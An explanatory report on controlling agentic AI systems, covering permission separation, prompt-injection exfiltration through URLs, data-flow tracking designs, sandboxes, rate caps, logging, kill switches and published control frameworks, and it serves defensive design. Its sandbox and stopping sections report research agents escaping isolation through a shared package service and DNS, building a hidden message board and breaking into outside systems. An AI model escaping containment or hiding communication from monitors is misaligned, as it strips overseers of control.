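An agent that can read records and write drafts, but not send them, cannot deliver a record directly to an outsider. *The security assumption agentic AI just broke* calls separating sending from reading and drafting the measure that teams most consistently underestimate. Its example is a sales agent that reads customer accounts and drafts emails. If the agent can also send emails, it needs only one more tool call to send an outsider a summary meant for a colleague. To enforce the separation, a company can give the permission to send to a different program and have it accept a draft only after the content and recipient have been checked.

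An agent can send data to an attacker just by opening a web page. Suppose a hidden instruction tells the agent to open an address on the attacker's server that ends in "?salary=52000". The server receives the whole address, including the salary. OpenAI's protection against this, called Safe Url, checks outgoing requests for information from the conversation. When it finds any, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

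Wei and Xiong would therefore define limits by effect instead of by tool. A grant would list which resources the agent may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change and how much it may spend. Opening the salary address would then count as a disclosure, even though the agent used a reading tool.

OpenAI describes the dangerous combination as a source and a sink. The source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an email, and the sink is an ability that becomes harmful in the wrong context, such as following a link. In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison named a more specific version the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the data and send it out, but this kind of theft fails if any one of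 the three is missing.

In October 2025, Meta turned this into a design rule, the *Agents Rule of Two*. Meta broadened the last item to include changing things as well as communicating, and advised that an agent combine no more than two of the three in one session unless a person supervises it. Maria's agent reads customers' emails and private order records, so under this rule it should not send replies unsupervised.

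The rule is easy to apply, but it leaves three gaps. It does little to prevent mistakes that involve no attacker, such as the deletion of the live database at Replit, because it allows an agent that reads no untrusted content to change anything. Two agents that each have two of the properties can together have all three if they exchange messages. Memory can also defeat the rule, which applies within one session, because a note that an attacker plants in one session may take effect in a later one.

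### Tracking where data came from

Data-flow tracking allows an agent to combine all three properties by controlling how information moves between them. The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). For a parcel enquiry, it would work roughly as follows:

1. One model sees only Maria's request and writes a short program: find the customer's email, extract the order number, look up the delivery date, and reply to the customer.
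2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the order number.
3. Conventional software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its origin and with who may see it.
4. Before the reply goes out, the software compares the labels with the company's rules.

A hidden instruction to copy in Bob cannot add a step, because the first model never reads the email. An attacker could still corrupt the order number so the program looks up another customer's order. The label on the delivery date would then show that the recipient may not see it, but only if someone had written that rule.

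On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Some of the loss comes from tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. If a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email requests, nobody can write the program before reading the email. Later in 2025, Microsoft researchers described FIDES, which lets the agent keep planning as it works and labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness. FIDES can refuse consequential actions once untrusted text has influenced the agent.

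Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems with their own model, which covers grants, plans, delegation, data flow and changing state. They found strong solutions for each part but no system covering all five. Their own design is untested in daily use.

Labels do not solve the mosaic effect either. If a support worker is allowed to see each of three documents, the labels on a summary of all three normally let her see that too. Somebody would have to write a rule about the combination to keep her from seeing the conclusion an agent draws from it.

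### Isolated environments

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent can run programs without reaching outside systems. If a coding agent works on a copy of a project in a sandbox, it can delete every file without damaging the original. The company can also limit the sandbox's network connections to a short list of addresses, so a misled agent has few places to send what it has read.

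Shared services can undermine this arrangement. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls that separated them from the internet. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how they did it. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service that supplied software packages. The models also reached the internet through this service and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

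OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed. The company required stronger sandboxes, removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. It also designed its network controls so that a single breach would not be enough to reach the internet.

On 20 September a research agent found another route, sending questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that matches website names to numerical addresses. OpenAI had not configured DNS securely, and then added blocks at two independent layers.

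Research agents are in one respect easier to isolate than office agents, which need live systems to do their work. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, makes the same distinction. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. When employees start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet, company messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's training, automatic checks and monitoring. Most companies' agents have this kind of access from the start.

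### Caps and the exposure calculation

A cap limits how much an agent can do before somebody notices a problem. If an agent performs *r* actions per unit of time, the number of actions before it stops is

*N* = *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂),

where *t*₁ is the time needed to detect the problem and *t*₂ the time needed to halt the agent. The table compares an agent that acts once a second with one that software limits to 50 actions an hour.

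| Time until the agent stops | One action a second | At most 50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 300 | Up to 50 |
| 4 hours | 14,400 | About 200 |

The capped agent can still take 50 actions in the first five minutes, because the cap allows it to use the whole hour's allowance at once. A second limit, such as five actions a minute, would prevent that. If the software resets the count on the hour, the agent could also take up to 250 actions in four hours, because a four-hour period that starts at 2:30 overlaps five clock hours.

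In OpenAI's September incident, responding to the alert took much longer than detecting the agent's behaviour. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. At one action a second, an agent could take about 10,000 actions in that time, at most 900 of them before the alert. Faster detection would have helped much less than a faster decision and a working way to stop the job.

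In an ordinary company the delay could easily be as long, since most of EMA's respondents also needed hours to contain an out-of-scope action.

A rate cap on tool calls restores some of the delay and effort that limited how much a person could do in a day. But it counts every call the same, and one call can delete a database or send a file with 10,000 records. Caps on money, recipients and records therefore protect better than a cap on tool calls alone.

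Several agents also need to share one cap. Wei and Xiong note that two agents with permission for one purchase each will buy two. A shared budget can also fail if both agents check it at the same time. If £100 remains, each agent sees enough money for an £80 order, and together they spend £160. To prevent this, the software has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step, so that the second agent finds only £20.

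Retries can also cause an agent to pay a supplier twice. If the connection fails just after the agent submits a payment, the agent may not know whether the payment went through and may submit it again. Payment systems commonly handle this by using a unique reference for each intended payment and ignoring a second request with the same reference.

### Reversible actions, backups and memory

Developers can easily add an undo period to some actions. A file system can keep deleted files in a separate folder for 30 days, and a document store can keep old versions. The agent should not be able to shorten that period, empty the folder or delete the old versions.

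Backups protect against changes that nobody notices until later, but only if the agent cannot reach them. The agent that cuts cloud-computing costs by deleting backups could not delete them if they were in a separate account for which it had no credentials. The company also has to practise restoring them. After an engineer deleted its live database in 2017, GitLab discovered that its regular backups had not been working. It recovered most of the data from a copy about six hours old that the engineer happened to have made by hand.

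An agent's memory needs its own limits, because a problem stored there can persist after a task ends. A company can keep separate memories for separate customers, record the source of each note, and delete notes after a fixed time. It can also stop the agent from saving text from an outside email as a lasting instruction. After an incident, rewriting the agent's instructions may not be enough, as in Tallam's experiment, so repair also means restoring the memory to a version saved before the incident.

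The July incident at OpenAI shows that these rules have to cover more than the feature labelled "memory". Any place an agent can write to and later read from can serve as memory, including a ticket, a shared folder or a package store.

### What a usable record contains

To investigate an incident, somebody has to be able to reconstruct what the agent did and why it was able to do it. *The security assumption agentic AI just broke* recommends a trace of the request, context, tool calls and outputs. TechRepublic adds authorisation decisions and the resources the agent reached. For Maria's parcel enquiry, a full record might look like this:

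| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Maria asks for a draft reply to a customer's email |
| Identity | The email agent, acting for Maria, with the version of its model and instructions |
| Context | The customer's email, the order record and any notes from memory |
| Tool calls | A search for one order and a saved draft, each with its arguments, time and authorisation decision |
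| Outputs | The delivery date that the order system returned, and the text of the draft |

Each part provides information that the others lack. Without the context, an investigator could see that the agent looked up the wrong customer but not the hidden sentence that led it to do so. She would also need a common task number to connect Maria's request to a search that a sub-agent made ten minutes later.

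The agent must not be able to edit or delete its own record, so the surrounding software should write that record to separate storage. A log that preserves every email and order the agent read is another copy of the company's private data, so the company has to restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it.

### Why complete logs can raise no alarm

A log is useful only if a person reads it or a program searches it for something specific. *The security assumption agentic AI just broke* repeats a scenario from the Cybersecurity Insiders report in which an analyst arrives on Monday and investigates an odd change in privileges. She traces it to a service account that an agent created 72 hours earlier, and finds that the agent has been writing to live systems all weekend. Even at one action a minute, the agent could have taken 4,320 actions in those 72 hours. The log contains every action,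 but no alert fired because nobody had written a rule for accounts created by agents.

The company might then close the case as an ordinary problem with a service account. It would remove the account but leave the agent able to create another.

Working at three in the morning is suspicious for a clerk but normal for an agent, so detection built for agents has to compare their actions with the task and with each other. Useful warning signs include creating an account or key, reading sources unrelated to the request, contacting a new destination soon after opening private records, and trying several routes after a refusal.

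OpenAI's research monitoring shows what a well-funded company can do. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity for each fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These review tool actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A company that rents a model normally can't inspect the model's internal activity, but it can check tool calls and sequences of activity in similar stages.

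The stages are necessary because harmful tasks are rare. In a hypothetical example, one task in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful tasks but also flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, 10,000 tasks will produce about 100 false alarms and 0.9 real ones. If a slower second check then dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, about one in seven of the remaining alerts is real, so staff have much more reason to investigate them.

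Detectors are of little use on systems they don't cover. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not seem to know its agents had built a message board. The company had closely monitored only the workloads it considered highest-risk. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that paying close attention to agents' logs and traces was "101 of agent monitoring".

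OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on duty have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible default because uncertainty leads to a pause instead of further discussion. Even so, an agent that acts once a second could take 3,600 actions in those 60 minutes, so the limits on each action still matter.

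### Stopping an agent

A stop button that depends on the agent's own software may fail when the company needs it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works even if the researcher who wrote the job did not include a way to stop it. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

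1. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
2. When the job next asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. The software refuses the request, so the agent cannot choose another action.

The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permission checks to save work. If Control Room fails, or somebody disables or tampers with it, the software "fails closed", meaning it refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns.

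If the September reviewers had decided to stop the job as soon as they began their review, a 35-second halt would have cut the illustrative total from about 10,000 actions to about 1,100. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to detect a problem or decide to stop, so a slower decision would have reduced the gain. An ordinary company could build a simpler version by routing all its agents' model requests through one gateway that can refuse them by task.

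Cutting off the model does not undo what the agent has already done, and it may not stop tasks already in progress. A script the agent started may keep running, and an email may still be in a queue. The company therefore also has to **revoke the agent's credentials**, cancel its scheduled jobs and hold its outgoing messages. Tokens that last only a few minutes make revocation easier, but the company also has to find any accounts or keys the agent created. In the weekend scenario, cancelling the agent's original key would have left the new service account working.

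**Sub-agents** need to stop when the agent that started them stops. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. If an administrator needed ten seconds to stop each one by hand, stopping them all would take almost 28 hours. A shared task number lets the administrator stop them all with one instruction, provided that each sub-agent inherits the number and cannot drop it.

**Half-finished work** can make a sudden stop harmful. Temporal's *See what's happening. Control what happens next* gives the example of an order for which the customer's payment has succeeded but fulfilment has not begun. Temporal sells software that records completed and pending steps, so staff can see where a process stopped and then finish the order or refund the customer. When the outcome of a step is unknown, they should check with the receiving system before repeating it. A company may therefore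 want two kinds of stop, one that lets the current transaction finish and one that cuts everything off at once.

Retirement is a planned stop, meant to avoid leftover credentials like those EMA found after abandoned pilots. To retire an agent properly, its owner has to revoke its keys, delete its accounts and schedules, remove it from other agents' lists of tools, and decide what to do with its memory and records. Disabling the agent for a few weeks before deleting anything is safer, because another process may depend on it.

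### What these controls cost

Monitoring has the clearest cost estimate. OpenAI estimates that its system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, though the share varies widely between workloads. At a similar rate, a company that spends $10,000 a month on its agents' model use would pay about $2,000 more a month, plus the salaries of the people who answer the alerts.

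Engineering work and delays can be a larger burden. OpenAI reports that its new isolation requirements took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays" to its research. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October because of the September incident.

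Limits also make agents less useful. CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an undefended system and used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that most vendors charge for. An agent without open web access cannot research an unfamiliar supplier, and a cap of 50 emails an hour will delay legitimate replies on a busy day. False alarms interrupt work, and a system that fails closed stops every agent it controls when it breaks down. That may be acceptable for research jobs but not for agents that route emergency calls.

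Many companies could easily add other limits without building new monitoring systems, such as restricting an agent to writing drafts, capping total daily refunds or moving backups to a separate account. The main drawback is that a limit sometimes blocks legitimate work, but a company can estimate how often this will happen from past records before turning the limit on. If a support team has never refunded more than £2,000 in a day, a daily cap of £3,000 will rarely block a legitimate refund.

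## What an adequate set of controls includes

A company can give its agents their own accounts, rotate their keys, approve their tools and log everything they do, and still have nothing that slows an agent down or limits how much it attempts. Counting the controls would not reveal this gap. A better test starts from what people contributed when they did the work themselves, which was delay, limited effort, doubt, and accountability for the result. A set of controls is adequate if it meets three conditions for each of these functions:

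1. At least one control performs the function for the agent.
2. Something outside the agent's model enforces that control.
3. Somebody has tested it under realistic conditions.

Past failures support the demands for outside enforcement and testing. The code freeze that failed to protect the Replit database existed only as text. GitLab's backups and OpenAI's kill switch both failed when needed.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, also favours enforcing limits outside the agent, such as by blocking a tool rather than instructing the agent not to use it. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to state as fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a model may judge better. A second model can therefore provide some of the scrutiny, as long as it does not also read the document that misled the agent.

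| What people supplied | Control that does the job for an agent | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A hold on outgoing payments and emails | Send a test payment and cancel it during the hold |
| Limited effort | Daily caps on money, records and recipients, shared by all the company's agents | Try to exceed a cap with several agents at once |
| Doubt | A check of each tool call against the grant, and a person's approval for rare, serious actions | Plant harmless bad requests and count how many get through |
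| Accountability | A separate identity, a named owner, a record the agent cannot edit, and a way to stop the agent | Trace an old action back to its request, and practise the stop |

Accountability is the hardest of these to transfer, because a log will not deter an agent. It has to deter the person who sets the agent's limits, so that person must be identified by name. IMDA would tie an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last two options are too loose, because only a person can be fired for what the agent does.

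The controls for doubt are also incomplete, because no tested control reliably prevents the mosaic effect. When a function has no working control, the company has to change the agent's job, for instance by giving it fewer sources or restricting who can use it.

Most of the controls in the table work whatever the cause of the harm, which weakens the objection that the test overlooks dangers people never posed, such as an agent obeying instructions hidden in white text on a white background. The test offers little guidance on repair, so backups and saved copies of an agent's memory have to come from the company's ordinary security programme.

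### Four published sets of controls

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies published in May 2026 lists more than 100 practices, grouped by stage:

- **Design:** each agent gets its own cryptographic identity in a trusted registry, and systems refuse any agent or key that is not in it.
- **Development:** engineers attack the agent in a sandbox, keep earlier versions to return to, and arrange for its permissions to shrink automatically if it behaves unexpectedly.
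- **Deployment:** the agent starts with little access and gains more in phases. It never gets write access to logs.
- **Operation:** a central checkpoint authorises every request, and a person approves high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators decide which actions those are, never the agent.

An appendix lists prerequisites for any system, such as encryption, rate limits and a rehearsed incident plan. It also says companies should use only components whose owner "fully understands" them, but nobody fully understands a large language model.

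The guidance does not rank its practices or mark a minimum set, so a small company can't tell which to adopt first. Some of the practices, such as setting a clear order of priority among the instructions in the agent's prompt, would also fail the test that a control be enforced from outside the agent. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies recommend approval by several agents, which adds little if the agents are copies of one model reading the same material.

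OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, organises its list by risk. NeuralTrust dates the list to 9 December 2025 and reports that every entry has a documented incident behind it. On its page *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, names entries including goal hijacking, memory poisoning and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. OWASP also introduced a principle of "least agency", which the security vendor Aikido summarises as granting only the autonomy a safe, bounded task requires. This is a useful addition to least privilege, since an agent with narrow access may still have too much freedom in how it uses it. But a company cannot tell from a list of risks whether its controls are sufficient, because controls do not map one-to-one onto risks.

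By October 2026, NIST had not yet drafted its overlays for agents. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select controls from the standard catalogue, modify them, add guidance and fill in values. For example, the catalogue lets organisations decide how often to review accounts, and an overlay for agents might specify every few days instead of every few months.

Singapore's framework gives more practical advice about human reviewers than the others. IMDA advises companies to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections or fast responses may mean that reviewers have stopped reading. The system should refuse an action if no reviewer is available or no approval policy covers it.

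| Set | Form | Position on sensitive work | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | More than 100 practices by stage | Advises against it | Advice |
| OWASP list | Ten risks | Limits autonomy to what the task needs | Voluntary |
| NIST overlays | Tailored controls, with none yet drafted for agents | Not yet stated | Optional |
| Singapore's framework | Recommendations in four areas, with company cases | Accepts it with tighter limits | Voluntary |

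The Five Eyes agencies and IMDA agree on least privilege, a separate identity for each agent, human approval for irreversible actions and gradual rollout. They disagree mainly about which tasks agents should do. The agencies would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, while IMDA's case studies include payroll, recruitment and the checks a private bank makes on its clients' wealth. The agencies also warn that agentic systems gather sensitive information in one place, which attracts attackers, but none of their practices deals with secrets that an agent infers from documents it is allowed to read.

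None of the four sets is binding in itself. NIST states that organisations are not required to use its overlays, although US federal agencies must apply the underlying catalogue. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A customer can make any of these sets binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

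### The procurement agent

A scenario in the Five Eyes guidance shows which controls matter most. An organisation uses an agent to handle procurement approvals and supplier correspondence. "To reduce friction", it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it checks these permissions only once, when the agent goes live. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under a trusted agent's name.

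The agencies do not describe the tool or the payments. Suppose the tool converts currencies, and the attacker uses the agent's access to replace the bank account in a supplier's contract and then approve an invoice payable to the new account. The table shows what each control would have done if it were the only one in place.

| Control added alone | Altered contract | Fraudulent payment |
|---|---|---|
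| Separate identity for the agent | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Credentials that expire in minutes | Not stopped while the agent is running | Not stopped while the agent is running |
| Approved tools and versions only | Stopped only if the attacker changed the tool's version | The same |
| No write access to contracts | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Payments matched to company records | Not stopped | Stopped only if the records are still correct |
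| Human approval of large payments | Not stopped | Sometimes stopped |
| Daily cap on payments | Not stopped | Loss limited |
| Separate log with alerts | Not stopped | Not stopped, but found sooner |

The separate identity doesn't help here because the attacker is acting through the agent that rightfully holds it. The list of approved tools also offers less protection if the converter sends its queries to an outside server, because the attacker can take over that server without changing the approved version of the converter.

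Matching payments to records is an old accounting control. The finance system pays an invoice only if it matches an order and the warehouse's confirmation that the goods arrived, and it pays only to the account on file. The control fails if the agent can edit the account on file, because the payment then matches a false record.

The smallest set that stops both harms therefore has two controls. The agent can read contracts and supplier records but not change them, and the finance system checks every payment against those records. If the agent could edit the records, an attacker could have it change the account listed there, and the payment would pass the check. Without the check, the attacker could have the agent approve a payment to someone who isn't in the records. The agent can still do its job, because it doesn't need to change contracts to approve purchases and write to suppliers.

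Those two controls stop this attack but would not pass the adequacy test, because they supply only doubt. If a clerk falls for a fraudulent letter and updates a supplier's bank details herself, the agent will pay the thief and every record will match. The company would need a few more controls:

- Someone who is not involved in the purchase confirms each new or changed bank account by calling a number already on file.
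- The first payment to that account waits a day.
- A daily cap limits the total. If the company normally pays £40,000 a day through the agent and sets the cap at £50,000, a fraud that goes unnoticed for three days can cost at most £150,000.
- A log the agent cannot edit records what each tool returned, and a named owner receives an alert when a bank account changes shortly before a payment.

The agent's email access also needs a limit, although the scenario does not depend on it. An agent that reads every contract and can email anyone could send one supplier's prices to a competitor. A recipient check should allow it to discuss a contract only with the supplier concerned.

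### Read-only agents and agents that move money

If the same company wanted an agent only to answer employees' questions about contracts, it could drop most of these controls. The agent would make no payments and send no emails, so the company would have none to match, hold or approve. The agent would still need to work within the permissions of the person asking, reply only to that person, and be unable to open outside web addresses. The company would also still need a log and an owner, and a cap on the number of records would replace the effort that once kept anyone from reading the whole archive. The mosaic effect would remain a risk.

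Agents that only read and draft can still do sensitive work. In a case IMDA describes, Bank of Singapore uses agents to read clients' tax filings, property documents and company reports and to draft a memo on where each client's wealth came from. The agents start only when a set workflow triggers them, and they make no decisions. Staff review the results after the agents assess the documents and again before anyone relies on the memo. The Five Eyes agencies' advice to avoid sensitive tasks would probably rule out this system, even though it cannot make payments or approve anything.

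Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that states which employees' records the agent may use, which expense claims are eligible, and the most it may transfer in total, which is base salaries plus a margin. Salaries and bank details stay inside protected hardware that the agent cannot read. The hardware also checks every action against the credential and records the ones it blocks.

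These controls cover most of the adequacy table. The ceiling limits the amount, the hardware enforces it outside the model, and the director is a named person who renews the authority every month. But a ceiling on the total would not catch a small payment to the wrong person, so keeping the bank details away from the agent matters as much as the limit. IMDA's description does not mention a hold before the transfer. Terminal 3 sells this kind of infrastructure, so independent evidence of how well it works would be useful.

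A company whose agents do many kinds of work can set separate controls for each task. Dayos, which sells workflow automation, did this for its own IT requests by scoring each type on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, run automatically, and Dayos audits a sample of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

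Dayos scores password resets and access requests as fully reversible, which is too generous. The company can cancel access it gave an impostor but cannot take back what the impostor read in the meantime. The agent closes these requests once the user confirms the result, and an impostor would confirm it too. Such tasks belong in the automatic group only if something outside the agent verifies who is asking.

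### Old controls, a new layer, or fewer tasks

The Five Eyes agencies recommend limiting agents to low-risk tasks until standards mature, and managing them within existing security frameworks because they run on ordinary software, hardware and networks. The task restriction is sensible where any of the four functions lacks a control. But a task can look low-risk until the agent combines what it reads, as when an IT-support agent inferred a confidential reorganisation from routine tickets. The agencies also give no criterion for when practices are mature enough to relax the restriction.

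Others argue that agents need a new layer of control over what they execute. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* calls traditional security "obsolete" because anyone can hijack an agent's intent with ordinary language. According to IMDA, the drug company MSD is building such a layer. MSD sorts its agents into five levels of autonomy and will not enable the higher levels until software at a central gateway can enforce policy while the agents run. Such a gateway can apply one cap to many agents and monitor whole chains of actions, which separate systems can't easily do. But it controls only the traffic that passes through it, and it can't check which bank account belongs to a supplier without access to the finance records.

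Ryan Kalember of Proofpoint (2026) argues that running untrusted code, mishandling data and losing credentials are decades-old problems that AI repeats at machine speed. His answer is "rigorous, proven controls" over what AI accesses, what it runs and which identity it signs in with. In *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, NIST also expects the controls for AI to be largely the same as those for any software.

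The procurement scenario mostly supports Kalember's view, because read-only access and payment matching together stop the fraud, and both are much older than agents. Ordinary discipline is a less convincing answer to the mosaic effect and to caps set for human speed. The Five Eyes agencies favour existing frameworks but also want a central checkpoint to authorise every request, which is close to what the advocates of a new layer are building.

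### Whether controls reduce incidents

Two surveys from 2026 seem to offer direct evidence on this, with opposite results. Teleport (2026), which sells identity management for infrastructure, reported that 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI systems had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the privileges a task needed. Eleven Market Research interviewed 205 senior infrastructure and security leaders for the study in December 2025.

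The gap is too large to be explained by chance. The release does not give the sizes of the two groups, but they can be estimated from the overall incident rate of 59%. If every respondent belonged to one group or the other, about 146 had over-privileged systems and 59 did not. There would then be roughly 111 incidents in the first group and 10 in the second, and the 59-point difference between their rates would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

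Proofpoint's survey of more than 1,400 security professionals in January 2026 produced a stranger result. Half of the organisations with AI security controls had experienced a confirmed or suspected incident, compared with 42% of all respondents. Since 63% had controls, the rate *y* among the rest follows from

0.63 × 0.50 + 0.37 × *y* = 0.42,

which gives *y* ≈ 0.28. Proofpoint does not publish that figure, and the calculation assumes that all the percentages cover the same respondents and count incidents in the same way. Taken at face value, it would mean that adopting controls raises the incident rate from 28% to 50%.

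Organisations with controls probably report more incidents because they notice more of them, use more AI, or bought the controls after something went wrong, not because the controls cause incidents. Teleport's result needs the same caution about cause and effect, even though it agrees with common sense.

**How much AI a company uses** could affect both its agents' privileges and its incidents. There is some sign of this in Teleport's own data, where 72% of organisations that were confident in their AI deployments reported incidents, against 33% of the others (Pitts, 2026, *2026 Research*). *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* describes a similar pattern in a survey by FusionAuth, another identity company, where the organisations that felt most prepared were hit hardest. Pitts suggests that confident organisations have deployed more complex workflows that they have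 not yet secured. That is reasonable, but it could equally apply to companies that give AI broad access. Pitts nevertheless writes that least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x", as if the survey had shown cause and effect.

A single hidden difference between the two groups could account for all of Teleport's result only if it were at least 4.5 times as common among the over-privileged organisations and also multiplied the incident rate by at least 4.5. As an invented example, suppose that heavy users of AI have an 80% incident rate and light users 10%, whatever privileges they grant. If heavy users made up 94% of the over-privileged group and 10% of the other, the two groups' incident rates would be 76% and 17%, even though privileges had no effect. Such a lopsided split is possible but not very likely, so narrower privileges probably do prevent some incidents.

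**How respondents learn about privileges** is a harder problem, because it could distort the result even if companies do not really differ. A security chief who has just investigated an incident knows what the agent could reach, and may well call it over-privileged. One who has had no incident has less reason to check, and may assume the access is about right. Teleport also counted suspected incidents, which made up 24 of the 59 percentage points. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure included incident detection and compliance automation, so the figures do not describe agents alone.

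Hagverdiyev's replay experiment is better evidence of causation because only the permissions differed, although it ran on a benchmark rather than in a company.

A large company could run a fairer trial on its own agents. It would narrow the permissions of a randomly chosen half first, send harmless planted attacks to both halves, and count how many attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks fail. It would need about 200 agents in each half, with one attack on each, to detect a fall in successful attacks from 20% to 10% with reasonable confidence. Random selection would spread heavy use, confident managers and past incidents evenly between the halves, and counting planted attacks would avoid relying on anyone's memory.
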